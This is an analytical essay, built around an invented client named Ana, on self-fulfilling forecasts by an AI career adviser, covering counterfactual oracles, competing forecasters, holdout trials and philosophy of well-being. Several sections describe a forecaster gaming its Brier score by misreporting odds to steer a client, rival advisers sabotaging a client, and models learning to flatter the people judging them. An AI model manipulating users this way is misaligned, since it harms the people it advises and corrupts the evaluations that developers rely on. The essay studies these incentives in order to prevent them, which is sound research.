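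Asking Ana for her verdict after five years resembles what Carroll and colleagues call *final reward*, which means judging everything the AI did by the preferences the person has at the end. This allows an AI to influence people without limit, because it ignores the preferences they had before. Its appeal is that people often understand their lives better in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. They suggest that such models may flatter people because a model can get a favourable judgement by influencing the person judging it. They argue this from how the training works, and support it with toy examples and theorems rather than measurements of users.

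Judging by a person's original preferences has problems too. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he is. Updating the AI's information as a person's preferences change doesn't solve the problem in general, because someone like Bob will ask for more of whatever changed him.

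They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their own proposal allows an AI to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences she could come to have. For Ana, those would include preferences that make her regret the workshop, so the adviser might have to say nothing.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

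*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI that answers questions and is scored only when nobody reads its answer. In a small, random share of cases, the system hides the answer, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. In all other cases, people read the answer and the AI gets no score, so it gains nothing by influencing them. The best-scoring forecast is the one that would be right if nobody heard it, which for Ana is the silent rate of 50%.

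Such a forecast can be wrong once people hear it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit changed to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error disappeared when its forecasts went unread, but not when they were published. On Ana's threshold curve, announcing 50% would likewise raise her chance to 55%.

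The method also requires the developers to withhold forecasts from some clients entering the workshop, then wait five years for their verdicts. If they withheld one forecast in a hundred, they would learn nothing from the other ninety-nine clients. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against hiding one AI's answer and then asking a second AI the same question, because the outcome would reflect the second answer. The same problem could arise if a client who received no forecast from Ana's adviser asked another adviser, which would be easy to do.

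*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model the AI uses for planning. This would avoid withholding forecasts from real clients, but the result would depend on how well the model represented people who had not heard a forecast.

### Advisers that compete

A forecaster can also gain by influencing which path a client takes. Suppose Ana has a 50% chance of endorsing organ building and a 25% chance of endorsing nursing, and the adviser's forecasts affect only her choice. If the adviser reports both honestly, she chooses organ building, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. If it falsely gives organ building 20%, she chooses nursing, and its expected score improves to 0.19, even though she will probably be unhappy there. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all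 outcomes alike can reliably prevent this.

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster would then gain nothing by sending Ana to nursing, because her greater predictability there would improve every forecaster's score equally. A forecaster that misreported the path she took would also score lower than an honest rival. Hudson proves that if Ana relies on the most favourable forecast for each path, she will choose the best path in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no forecaster could do better by changing its own forecasts. The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities.

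Hudson also tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions people chose but much less accurate across the full set of actions. The choosers' results also stopped improving, whereas they kept improving when the models competed. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

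The forecast may still affect how Ana feels about organ building after she has chosen it. Competition between two advisers can help if her response is gentle, with her chance of enjoying the work drifting towards the average of their forecasts. Each adviser then gets its best relative score by announcing the silent rate. But if she responds to the average on the threshold curve, competition can encourage sabotage. When both advisers announce 90%, neither has an advantage. If one switches to 0%, the average falls to 45% and Ana's chance falls to 37.5%. The adviser that switched gets the better Brier score, 0.375 against 0.51, by making her less likely to enjoy the work.

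Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast avoids this kind of influence only if its conditions include everything through which hearing the forecast could affect the outcome. A forecast for Ana would have to specify how much she practises, which jobs the workshop master gives her and how hopefully she interprets a dull afternoon. Few clients could use such a forecast, and nobody could be sure that it included everything.

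They also propose scoring only the gap between the forecast, *r*, and the resulting probability, *q*, leaving out the unpredictability of the outcome. Developers cannot observe one client's probability, but they can estimate the squared gap from two similar clients who hear the same forecast. They take the difference between forecast and outcome for each client and multiply the two differences. On average, the product equals (*r* − *q*)². This score gives no reward for exaggerating on the drift curve, and on Ana's threshold curve it rates forecasts of 20%, 48% and 90% equally.

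### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

Plain retraining is itself a possible remedy. Whenever developers update the adviser, they treat the verdicts they have collected as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that retraining therefore does not favour the more predictable self-consistent forecasts. They think such a system could be safer, because its forecasts would be honest and it would not choose between self-consistent forecasts to further any goal.

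The protection lasts only while developers do not select versions by the outcomes those versions produce. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent such selection from rewarding influence by moving models between separate copies of the environment, so that one model's influence would benefit another. This worked well in their simple tests but not in the simulated news recommender.

Even if developers remove the incentive, the adviser's first forecast still determines whether retraining on the threshold curve ends at 20% or 90%. Either way, the adviser would greatly change Ana's chance of loving the work, even though its training didn't reward doing so.

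## What an accurate forecast of endorsement is evidence of

Whatever the developers reward, Ana still has to decide what to make of a forecast that came true. She might reason like this:

1. The adviser reliably predicts whether people will endorse a path.
2. When someone endorses a path after living it, that indicates that the path suits her.
3. So when the adviser forecasts that someone will endorse a path, that indicates that the path suits her.

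On some views, a path is good for a person because they endorse it, so their endorsement isn't evidence of any further fact. Suppose instead that whether organ building suits Ana depends on what she was like before the adviser spoke, and that her judgement after five years is a good but imperfect sign of whether it does. Even then, the argument can fail, because its two premises may be true in different circumstances. The adviser earned its reputation among clients who had heard its forecasts. The idea that endorsement indicates fit comes mostly from ordinary life, where people often take up work without hearing a confident forecast of how they will feel about it.

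### How much Ana's endorsement shows

Say there is a 50% chance that organ building suits Ana. Without hearing a forecast before she enters the workshop, she has an 80% chance of endorsing the path if it suits her and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Hearing "you will love it" first raises these chances to 98% and 82%. The figures are invented, but they average out to her overall endorsement rates of 50% without the forecast and 90% with it.

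Bayes's theorem gives the chance that the work suits her once she has endorsed it:

- in silence: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80
- after the announcement: (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.82) ≈ 0.54

The same result is easier to see with a hundred people like Ana, half of whom the work suits.

| What they heard | Glad, and it suits them | Glad, though it doesn't suit them | Share of the glad whom it suits |
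|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| "You will love it" | 49 | 41 | 54% |

Endorsement is evidence of fit only to the extent that people are more likely to endorse a path that suits them than one that doesn't. They are four times as likely to when the adviser stays silent, but only about 1.2 times as likely to after the adviser announces the forecast. Ana may be right that she is glad to be there, but knowing this raises our estimate of the chance that the work suits her by only four percentage points.

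Disappointment, on the other hand, becomes better evidence. If Ana regretted the workshop after hearing that she would love it, the chance that it suited her would fall to 10%, compared with 20% if she had heard nothing. But only about ten people in a hundred would learn anything this way.

### What she learns from hearing the forecast

Ana hears the forecast five years before she can judge the work, and what she can infer from it then depends on which people the adviser gives it to. "You will love it" would come true for 98% of the people whom organ building suits and 82% of those it doesn't, so an adviser that aimed only to be right most of the time could say it to everyone. If it does, Ana would have heard the forecast whether or not the work suits her, and the chance that it suits her stays at 50%.

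Suppose instead that the adviser can recognise fit and says "you will love it" to nine in ten of the people whom the work suits and one in ten of the others. Someone who hears it then has a 90% chance of being suited to the work. The words and their effect on the listener could be the same as before, but now they are evidence that the work suits the listener, because the adviser says them mostly to people it suits.

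Ana can't reliably tell from the adviser's track record which of these advisers she has consulted. An adviser that picked only people suited to the craft would be right 98% of the time, and one that picked people at random would be right 90%. Even an adviser that picked only people unsuited to the craft would be right 82% of the time.

A weather forecaster who is right on 90% of days may or may not be skilled, depending on how often it rains. Anyone can work out from local rainfall records how well a forecaster with no skill would do. To judge the adviser in the same way, Ana would need to know how often people love a craft that somebody picked at random and told them they would love. An ordinary record of successful forecasts doesn't include that number.

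A large announcement effect also gives developers less reason to improve the adviser's insight. Suppose these chances hold for any forecast of 60% or more, as on the threshold curve. An adviser that cannot tell its clients apart will announce 90% to all of them and get an expected Brier score of 0.090. One that can will announce 98% to some and 82% to the rest, and score about 0.084. If nobody heard the forecasts, the same ability would improve the score from 0.25 to 0.16, a gain fourteen times as large.

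### Forecasts of the silent rate

The adviser could instead tell Ana, "If you entered the workshop without hearing any forecast, you would have a 74% chance of being glad you entered." Announcing this cannot make it true, because it is about what would happen if Ana heard no forecast. Boeken and colleagues use the term *forecast-invariant* for a target that no announcement can change.

A forecast of the silent rate is also more informative about fit. On Ana's figures, a silent rate of *r* implies that the chance the work suits her is (*r* − 0.2) / 0.6, so a silent rate of 74% implies a 90% chance. For an announced rate, the formula is (*r* − 0.82) / 0.16, so a rate of 90% implies only a 50% chance. Each percentage point of error in a forecast of the announced rate shifts the result by more than six points, compared with less than two for the silent rate.

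Ana cannot check such a forecast in her own case, though. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are *observationally correct*, meaning right about conditions that can still arise once the forecaster has spoken, from those that are *counterfactually correct*, or right about conditions that no longer can. For Ana, a forecast of her silent rate can be only counterfactually correct. Her being glad five years later would fit a silent rate of 20% almost as well as one of 80%. A careless adviser could quote a high silent rate to every client, and none of them could prove it wrong from her own experience.

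It is also unclear whether the forecast should assume only that people don't see it, or that they see no other forecasts either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking an AI model to predict what would happen in a world where nobody sees its predictions. But people in that world might still consult other predictive models. The paper concludes that it is safest to predict only from worlds that contain no powerful AI systems.

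Ana's problem is similar but milder. If a friend and two other AI systems would have told her the same thing, she might have had a 90% chance of loving the work even without this adviser, whether or not it suited her. She would learn more about fit from a forecast that assumes nobody tells her this, but there may be few people left who haven't been told the same thing and whose experience could confirm the forecast.

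### Sealed and withheld forecasts

Other people can provide the check that Ana cannot. The simplest method is a sealed forecast. The adviser records its forecast, the client enters the workshop without seeing it, and someone opens it only after she has given her verdict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Grunberg and Modigliani called a prediction *private* if it could not affect events and *public* if it could. A sealed forecast is private until someone opens it, as long as the workshop master doesn't see it either.

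| Whom the adviser picks for organ building | Forecasts that come true when announced | Forecasts that come true when sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Only people it suits | 98% | 80% |
| People at random | 90% | 50% |
| Only people it doesn't suit | 82% | 20% |

The sealed forecasts separate the three advisers far better than the announced ones do. They also show that, contrary to intuition, an adviser with a lower accuracy rate can be better at picking people. On these figures, an adviser that is right 74% of the time with sealed forecasts has picked people suited to the craft nine times out of ten, while one that is right 90% of the time with announced forecasts has picked no better than chance.

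A sealed forecast is useful only if the client takes the path without seeing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about their oracle, whose answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden. But people who enter a workshop unprompted probably differ from those who, like Ana, went in largely on the adviser's word. The adviser could instead recommend the workshop to everyone and say nothing about how they would feel, but many would take the recommendation itself as a forecast.

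A better method is to wait until people have accepted a place and then decide at random who hears the forecast. The counterfactual oracle already uses such a random draw, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) presents as a coin toss. The toss is meant to remove the system's incentive to influence people, but it would also produce the two groups needed to measure the announcement effect.

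Medical researchers have proposed a similar procedure for risk scores, which estimate how likely a patient is to develop a condition. If high scores prompt doctors to treat patients successfully, a model trained on those patients' records will underestimate the risk to similar patients without treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, suggest updating the model with records from a *holdout set* of people whose treatment the score doesn't guide. If the set is too small, the updated score will be inaccurate, and if it is too large, many patients will go without the score's benefits. They give ways of estimating the best size and try them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy.

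*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) stresses that patients in the holdout set can still receive every treatment available to the others, but their doctors don't see the score. Because the two groups are chosen at random and differ only in whether doctors see the score, comparing them shows the score's effect, much as a clinical trial shows the effect of a drug.

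### Altered forecasts and the number of people needed

Researchers can also alter forecasts instead of withholding them, as Adomavicius et al. and OkCupid did. Altered forecasts can show how strongly people respond to different numbers, but testing the adviser's insight requires giving the same encouragement for different options. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest something similar for an oracle that chooses research projects. Funders would support both the project it names and one picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

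In a career version of this test, half the clients would be told that they will love the craft the adviser picked for them, and the other half would be told the same about a craft chosen at random. If both groups ended up equally content, the adviser's choices would have added nothing. On Ana's figures, if a random craft suits half of all clients, an adviser with perfect insight would leave 98% of the first group content, compared with 90% of the second. With sealed forecasts, the difference would be much larger, at 80% compared with 50%.

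Small differences are expensive to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, describe a test in which researchers assign one of two predictions to each person by a random draw and then compare the outcomes. They estimate how many people each group needs for a standard statistical test at the 5% level:

*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

Here *s* is the sum of the two groups' true rates and *d* is the difference between them.

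| True rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | about 10 |
| 50% and 60% | about 190 |
| 50% and 52% | about 4,800 |

These group sizes are bare minimums, because the expected difference would be only just significant and a study would miss it by chance about half the time. Doubling the groups would reduce that risk to roughly one in five.

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with the people available. In their simulations, even 10,000 people per group were too few when the two rates were almost equal. Ten apprentices in each group might be enough to detect the 40-point effect invented for Ana, but the 10-point effect that the television experiments suggest would take hundreds, and a small craft may not have that many.

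Their formula also assumes that a forecast affects everyone alike. Suppose the work suits half the people, and an announcement makes them complacent, lowering their chance of endorsing it from 80% to 50%, but encourages the other half, raising theirs from 20% to 50%. The average would be 50% with or without the announcement, so researchers who compared only averages would find no effect. Yet endorsement would no longer be evidence of fit. To notice this, the researchers would need to compare the adviser's sealed judgements with the outcomes in each group separately.

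### Learning the effect from existing records

Even with years of records, developers can't replace an experiment just by checking whether clients who heard "you will love it" ended up happier than those who heard "you will not". Gower-Winter and Krempl explain that an adviser bases its predictions on what it knows about each person, so the two groups differed before it spoke. If the first group ended up happier, the adviser might be perceptive, influential, or both.

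Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when records can distinguish these possibilities. They want to know the average outcome for a person with given characteristics if someone set her forecast to a given value. This quantity is *identifiable* if, under their assumptions, only one answer fits the data. If it is not identifiable, even an unlimited number of records could not settle the answer.

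The usual obstacle is that most predictive models are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same forecast to people with the same characteristics. Suppose each client has an aptitude score *x* between 0 and 1, and her chance of endorsing the path is:

*αx* + *β* × forecast

The number *α* measures the contribution of aptitude and *β* that of the announcement. If the adviser always announces the client's aptitude, *x*, every client's chance is (*α* + *β*)*x*. Records showing that chance to be 0.9*x* would fit both an adviser with no influence (*α* = 0.9, *β* = 0) and one whose announcement alone mattered (*α* = 0, *β* = 0.9). The records cannot distinguish these two possibilities because no client with a low aptitude ever heard a high forecast.

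Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem applies to deterministic forecasts in general unless researchers can make further assumptions. They also identify three situations in which researchers can recover the effect.

The most reliable way to measure a forecast's effect is to have the adviser add random variation to its forecasts. People with the same aptitude will then hear different numbers, and the differences in their outcomes will show the effect. The developers can draw conclusions about any forecast that a given kind of person had some chance of hearing.

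Developers can also recover the announcement's effect if the forecasting model is more complicated than the real relationship between people's characteristics and their outcomes. If the adviser announced *x*² instead of *x*, a client's chance would be *αx* + *βx*². Developers who knew that aptitude had a linear effect could attribute the *x*² term to the announcement. But if aptitude's effect were curved, they would mistake some of it for the announcement's effect. Assuming linearity seems risky for something as poorly understood as loving a craft.

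In the last situation, an adviser gives only a few possible forecasts. Suppose it says "you will love it" to everyone whose aptitude is at least 0.6 and "you will not" to everyone else. People who score 0.59 and 0.61 are nearly identical, so a sudden jump in endorsement at 0.6 is probably due to the forecast. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*. It shows the effect only near the cut-off, unless the effects of aptitude and the forecast simply add together. Another weakness in Ana's case is that few people would enter a workshop after hearing that they would dislike it, and those who did would probably be unusually determined.

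Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their results on census data about income, with an invented effect of the predictions on people's outcomes. They trained a second model to predict each person's outcome from her characteristics and the prediction made about her, then tested it on outcomes produced under a different predictor. When the original predictions were deterministic and linear, the second model attributed the outcomes entirely to the predictions and did worse than a model that ignored them. Adding even a little random noise to the predictions solved the problem, as did rounding them or using a more complicated predictor.

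In that last finding, a small, seemingly harmless change to the forecast revealed the slope everywhere because the invented effect was a straight line. On Ana's threshold curve, varying the forecast between 87% and 93% would not change her chance of endorsing the path. Developers might conclude that their adviser had no influence when it had raised her chance by 40 points. They also couldn't learn the silent rate by varying the number, since everyone in their data would have heard some number. They would have to withhold the forecast from some people.

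Developers must also keep a record of what each client heard, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say is rarely available in public datasets. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Perdomo and others used the method in 2023 to evaluate a system that predicts which pupils in Wisconsin will drop out of high school. In that system, a prediction turns out false if the warning succeeds in keeping the pupil in school. Ana's adviser would need the same kind of analysis for forecasts that tend to make themselves true.

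### The difficulty of testing forecasts about a whole life

Altering a forecast usually involves deception. King and Mertens note that the researchers at Oak School apparently told neither the pupils nor their parents about the experiment. Rosenthal and Jacobson did only raise expectations, so that no child would suffer from a bad forecast. King and Mertens think it is generally hard to study such predictions without deliberately misleading the people involved. Developers could warn clients that some forecasts are false, but the clients might then trust all of them less, and the study would understate the adviser's effect in ordinary use.

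An accurate forecast can still do harm. Researchers who already knew the threshold curve could assign its self-consistent forecasts of 20% and 90% at random without telling anyone anything false. The people who heard "20%" and came to regret their apprenticeship would still have a serious complaint.

An adviser can withhold a forecast without saying anything false, and clients can agree to this in advance, but it can still leave some of them worse off. If 90% of apprentices who hear the forecast end up glad of their work, compared with 50% of those who don't, withholding it from a hundred apprentices means that about forty fewer will be glad. The more an adviser's encouragement helps people, the harder it is to justify a control group, but nobody knows how much it helps until someone has run the comparison.

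A film service can learn from someone's responses to hundreds of recommendations, but Ana will probably enter a new craft only once or twice. Developers will also have replaced the adviser many times before a trial produces five-year verdicts. The results might still show roughly how people respond to confident forecasts, but they would be weaker evidence about whether the current version can recognise fit.

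The people in a trial may also differ from Ana. They agreed to take part, and in the safest design they had accepted a place before hearing anything. They may know more about the work than she did, and the school experiments suggest that forecasts have less influence on people who know more. If so, the trial would underestimate a forecast's effect on someone who had no idea what to expect.

Apprentices also talk to one another. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a forecast for one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, but an apprentice who expects to love the work may cheer up a colleague who heard no forecast. That would narrow the gap between the groups and make the forecast look less influential than it is.

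### When Ana only wants to know whether she will be glad

Ana may object that none of this matters to her, because she has already heard the forecast. She wants to know whether she will be glad in five years, and the probability of that is 90%, whatever would have happened if she hadn't heard it. Heitzig (2026) makes a general argument of this kind in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. Once someone has read an answer, a forecast that assumes she never learns it "describes the wrong world". People consult forecasters because they want to be informed, and so influenced, by what they hear, and Heitzig therefore regards the influence as the point of asking.

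This is right about the question Ana is asking. If she is wondering whether to enter the workshop after talking to the adviser, a forecast of 50% would be much too low. The developers can also check the announced rate by counting how many of the clients who heard the forecast were glad.

But her question has no single answer until the adviser decides what to say, because on the threshold curve, forecasts of 20%, 48% and 90% would each come true if announced. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this choice for its own ends, and proposes that the adviser announce a range fixed by a rule set in advance. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the rate with no information to the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at that rate and repeatedly replacing the forecast with the rate that announcing it would produce. In Ana's case, the forecast would go from 50%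 through 55% and 72.5% to 90%, so she would hear "between 50% and 90%".

An advantage of the proposal is that one end of the range is Ana's silent rate. If the adviser told her which end was which, she could learn about her fit from one number and her prospects from the other. But the rule doesn't protect people near the threshold. A client with a silent rate of 45% would hear "between 20% and 45%", which is far more discouraging, even though that client is only slightly less likely than Ana to enjoy the work. The result also depends on how people respond to ranges, which Heitzig assumes rather than measures.

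Even if Ana cares only about being glad, a forecast for one path isn't enough for her to choose between paths. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nursing would suit her, and that confident encouragement would affect her the same way it does in organ building. Her silent rate for nursing would be 74% and her announced rate about 96%. An adviser that told her she would love organ building would probably be right, but she would have had a better chance of being glad as a nurse. To find this out, she would have to compare how likely she would be to endorse each path if the adviser recommended it with equal confidence.

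## Whether a preference is worth less because a forecast produced it

Suppose Ana is one of the clients who love organ building only because they heard that they would. If the adviser had said nothing, she would have left the workshop in her second year. Instead, she will love the work until she retires. Her love is poor evidence that the craft suited her all along, since most people who hear the forecast end up glad whether or not it suited them. But loving one's work may itself be part of what makes a life good. Whether Ana's love is worth less because the forecast caused it depends partly on what determines *well-being*, which is how well a life goes for the person living it.

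### What the love adds to her life

According to *hedonism*, a life is good for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. An afternoon that Ana enjoys is equally good for her whether she enjoys it because of her temperament or because of a forecast. But if the forecast changed her opinion of her afternoons but not how much she enjoys them, she has gained little beyond the comfort of thinking well of her life.

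*Desire-fulfilment theories* hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. The simplest version counts every desire. Derek Parfit rejects it in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines that he meets a stranger who seems to be fatally ill, and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery improves Parfit's life. Another version therefore counts only desires about one's own life. Ana's desire to build organs is about her own life, and she fulfils it every working day. Neither version discounts her desire because of how it arose.

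Some philosophers deny that creating a desire and then fulfilling it benefits anyone. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum essay, defends *preference-affecting views*, which favour satisfying people's preferences but are neutral about creating new preferences that will be satisfied. The essay adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson. A happy man loves his spouse, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would erase these attachments and leave him wanting only to read about science. He would be so content doing this that he would be better off on every measure of subjective well-being. The essay argues that taking the pill would be worse for him if he doesn't want it. The pill looks beneficial only by the standards of desires he would have only if he took it.

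On one view of this kind, the only preferences that count are those a person would have whatever happened. Ana's future love of organ building would then give the adviser no reason to make the forecast, because without it she would have no such love to disappoint. But if the apprenticeship took her away from a choir she would miss in any case, that loss would count. This seems too strict, because it would also mean that a lifelong enjoyment of music was no reason to introduce a child to it, if the child would never have missed it. The essay mentions a compromise on which new satisfied desires do count, but can outweigh existing attachments only if the gain is large enough. Its author rejects even that as imposing too much on people.

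Parfit also considered a theory on which what is good for people is to do worthwhile things and to want strongly to do them. Neither is enough alone. On this theory, the cause of Ana's love hardly matters, but its object matters a great deal. Without the forecast, she would have spent two years doing something worthwhile that she didn't much care about, so the forecast may have supplied the desire that was missing. If the adviser had instead led her to love counting blades of grass, which is John Rawls's example, her love would have added little.

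*Objective-list theories* hold that some things, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, Ana's love is useful mainly because it keeps her practising until she can build a good instrument. Some lists also include autonomy, or running one's own life, so the cause of her love could matter directly if believing the adviser made her less autonomous.

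Among these theories, only the view that ignores newly created preferences and the lists that include autonomy treat Ana's love of the work as worth less because of its origin. Someone who still feels that it is worth less may be wondering whether the prospect of loving the work was a good reason for her to take it up five years earlier.

### Being glad later and having a reason now

People often choose by predicting what they will be glad to have done. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened, which is close to endorsement and need not involve feeling cheerful.

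The same reasoning can support choices that look like mistakes. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. Parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that would let him perceive speech, can predict that if they decline it, they will love the adult he becomes and will not wish he were someone quite different. Harman thinks the girl should wait and the parents should choose the implant.

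These predictions would be easy to dismiss if the later gladness were irrational or rested on misleading evidence, as in Harman's example of a drug that leads someone to make terrible choices and be delighted with them. But the young mother isn't deluded. She can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life that contains her child.

Harman traces the reasoning to a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. It holds that if a person reasonably believes she will later have a reasonable preference, and that she won't be worse placed to judge by then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, so a person can treat her better-informed later self as an expert. Preferences differ because attachment can make it reasonable to prefer something that is not best.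 The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves a particular child. Before she conceives, there is no child to love, so she has no basis for the preference yet. "I'll be glad I did it" can therefore be true, and the gladness reasonable, without giving her a reason to act.

Harman still thinks that being glad later is usually a good reason to believe that one should do something, though other facts can defeat it. The reasoning works for the paper because an evening's work really would make things better, which is also why she would be glad of it. It fails if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

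Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime is the closest to Ana's case. Someone who likes challenging authority and doesn't mind being lazy knows that service would make him tougher and more respectful, and that he would come to value the change. Harman argues that this isn't a good reason to enlist. After five years in the organ workshop, Ana may likewise be unable to identify with the nurse she might have been. An announcement effect is a further reason to discount her gladness. In the paper example, later gladness supports the choice because it comes from the choice having been better. To the extent that the forecast made Ana glad, her gladness doesn't come from the workshop having been the better choice.

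In a note, Harman considers a simpler diagnosis, that a fact cannot justify an action if it depends on that action. She doubts this would explain every bad case. It also seems too strong, since the pleasure of a meal depends on eating it and is a good reason to eat. Some theories of well-being treat Ana's future love in the same way. Harman acknowledges that on a desire-satisfaction view, the satisfied desires that follow a choice can be what makes it right. Her argument is therefore strongest against people who think being glad is a *sign* of a good choice, and weaker against those who think it is part of what a good choice achieves.

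### When one person predicts for another

Parents often tell a child who dislikes piano lessons that she will be glad of them one day. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks whether such a prediction can show that making her take them is permissible, a separate question from whether the lessons are best for her. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had defended parental power as a wager that children will later see the wisdom of the restrictions.

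Howard tests the idea on a supposedly true story. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns told French television viewers that his father had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. Even if the father had reasonably predicted this gratitude, it would not have justified breaking his son's legs.

In a related example from Rawls, a psychiatrist plans to use shock therapy to replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another, and the patient will afterwards approve of both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist can defend the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have given it to her. That explains what would cause her approval but does not justify the treatment.

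Howard thinks Rawls dismisses the psychiatrist's defence too quickly. If the treatment simply implants the patient's approval, that approval justifies nothing. But she may have since developed values that she can defend without mentioning the treatment. The treatment caused those values, but everyone's values have causes, including their bodies, their circumstances and the people who raised them. Parents and teachers regularly influence what children care about, often against the children's will, and few people object to education on that ground.

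The adviser chooses which craft to tell Ana she will love, though it does not decide for her as a parent decides for a child. If it recommends organ building only because she will be glad, and she will be glad only because it recommended organ building, its defence is as circular as the psychiatrist's. Ana may be able to give better reasons, such as hearing a pipe sound cleanly for the first time, or making something that a congregation will sing to for a century.

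Howard also distinguishes accepting an outcome from endorsing the decision behind it. A father gambles his child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy about the money and still think the father should never have gambled it. Likewise, Ana could be glad to be an organ builder without approving of how the adviser led her to become one.

Howard proposes comparing the attitudes that would follow from every available option. If the clown's father had left his son's legs alone, the son would have been glad of that too, and nobody could suspect him of merely making the best of an injury. The comparison therefore favours leaving the legs alone. In Harman's example of choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, she would be glad if she worked and would regret it if she went to the film. For the deaf child, the comparison favours neither choice,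 because he would reasonably be glad either way. Howard also rejects Harman's assumption that it is worse to be deaf, and thinks the parents may be right to decline the implant, though they would need other reasons.

Harman treats a single prediction that someone will be glad of a choice as a reason that other facts can defeat, while Howard thinks it isn't a reason on its own. Someone choosing between writing a paper and seeing an old friend may be glad whichever she does, so predicting that she will be glad she wrote the paper does not show that writing it is better. Howard's view fits Ana's situation well, because an adviser that talks only about organ building gives her nothing to compare it with.

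Howard, in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, discusses patients who had a stem-cell transplant with very intense chemotherapy for recurrent lymphoma. Beforehand, they often saw death as the only alternative and felt they had no choice. Afterwards, a significant number said they would not consent to it again, and palliative care now seemed a real option to them. Howard argues that a prediction of regret can make the next patient face the possibility that her priorities will change, without necessarily showing that she is about to make a mistake. Ana could likewise treat the adviser's forecast as news that the workshop may change what she cares about.

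### A forecast that could make either life loved

Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) examines how hard it is to compare lives when a person's preferences depend on which life she chooses. Suppose a woman knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries and married if she stays single. Whatever she does, her later preference will count against it. Howard finds a similar character in Milo, from the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who wants to be out of school whenever he is in it and back in school whenever he is out.

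The opposite problem arises if a person would prefer whichever life she led. An adviser might be so persuasive that Ana would come to love either organ building or nursing if it told her she would. These invented ratings, out of ten, show how she would judge both lives while living each one.

| The life Ana leads | Her rating of organ building | Her rating of nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Organ builder | 9 | 4 |
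| Nurse | 4 | 9 |

Ana would be certain she had chosen the better life whether she became an organ builder or a nurse. We can't use her later preference to rank the two lives, because the adviser determines that preference by choosing which path to praise. The adviser could justify either recommendation afterwards by pointing to how she feels.

Bykvist argued that how someone would have felt about a life if she had never led it is irrelevant to what she should prudently do. On this view, neither four in the table counts, and the comparison is between Ana's rating of organ building as an organ builder and her rating of nursing as a nurse. These ratings are tied. If they were nine and seven, she would have a reason to choose the life she would rate nine.

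Harman gives an example that counts against choosing by strength of feeling. Mary has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, so she knows she shouldn't have one. But if she did, she would love the child and find the thought of the child not existing unbearable. She would be far gladder of the unwise choice than she would have been of the prudent one, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does. Forecasts add another problem for this method, because if more emphatic encouragement could raise Ana's rating of nursing from seven to nine, comparing the ratings would partly measure how emphatic the adviser had been.

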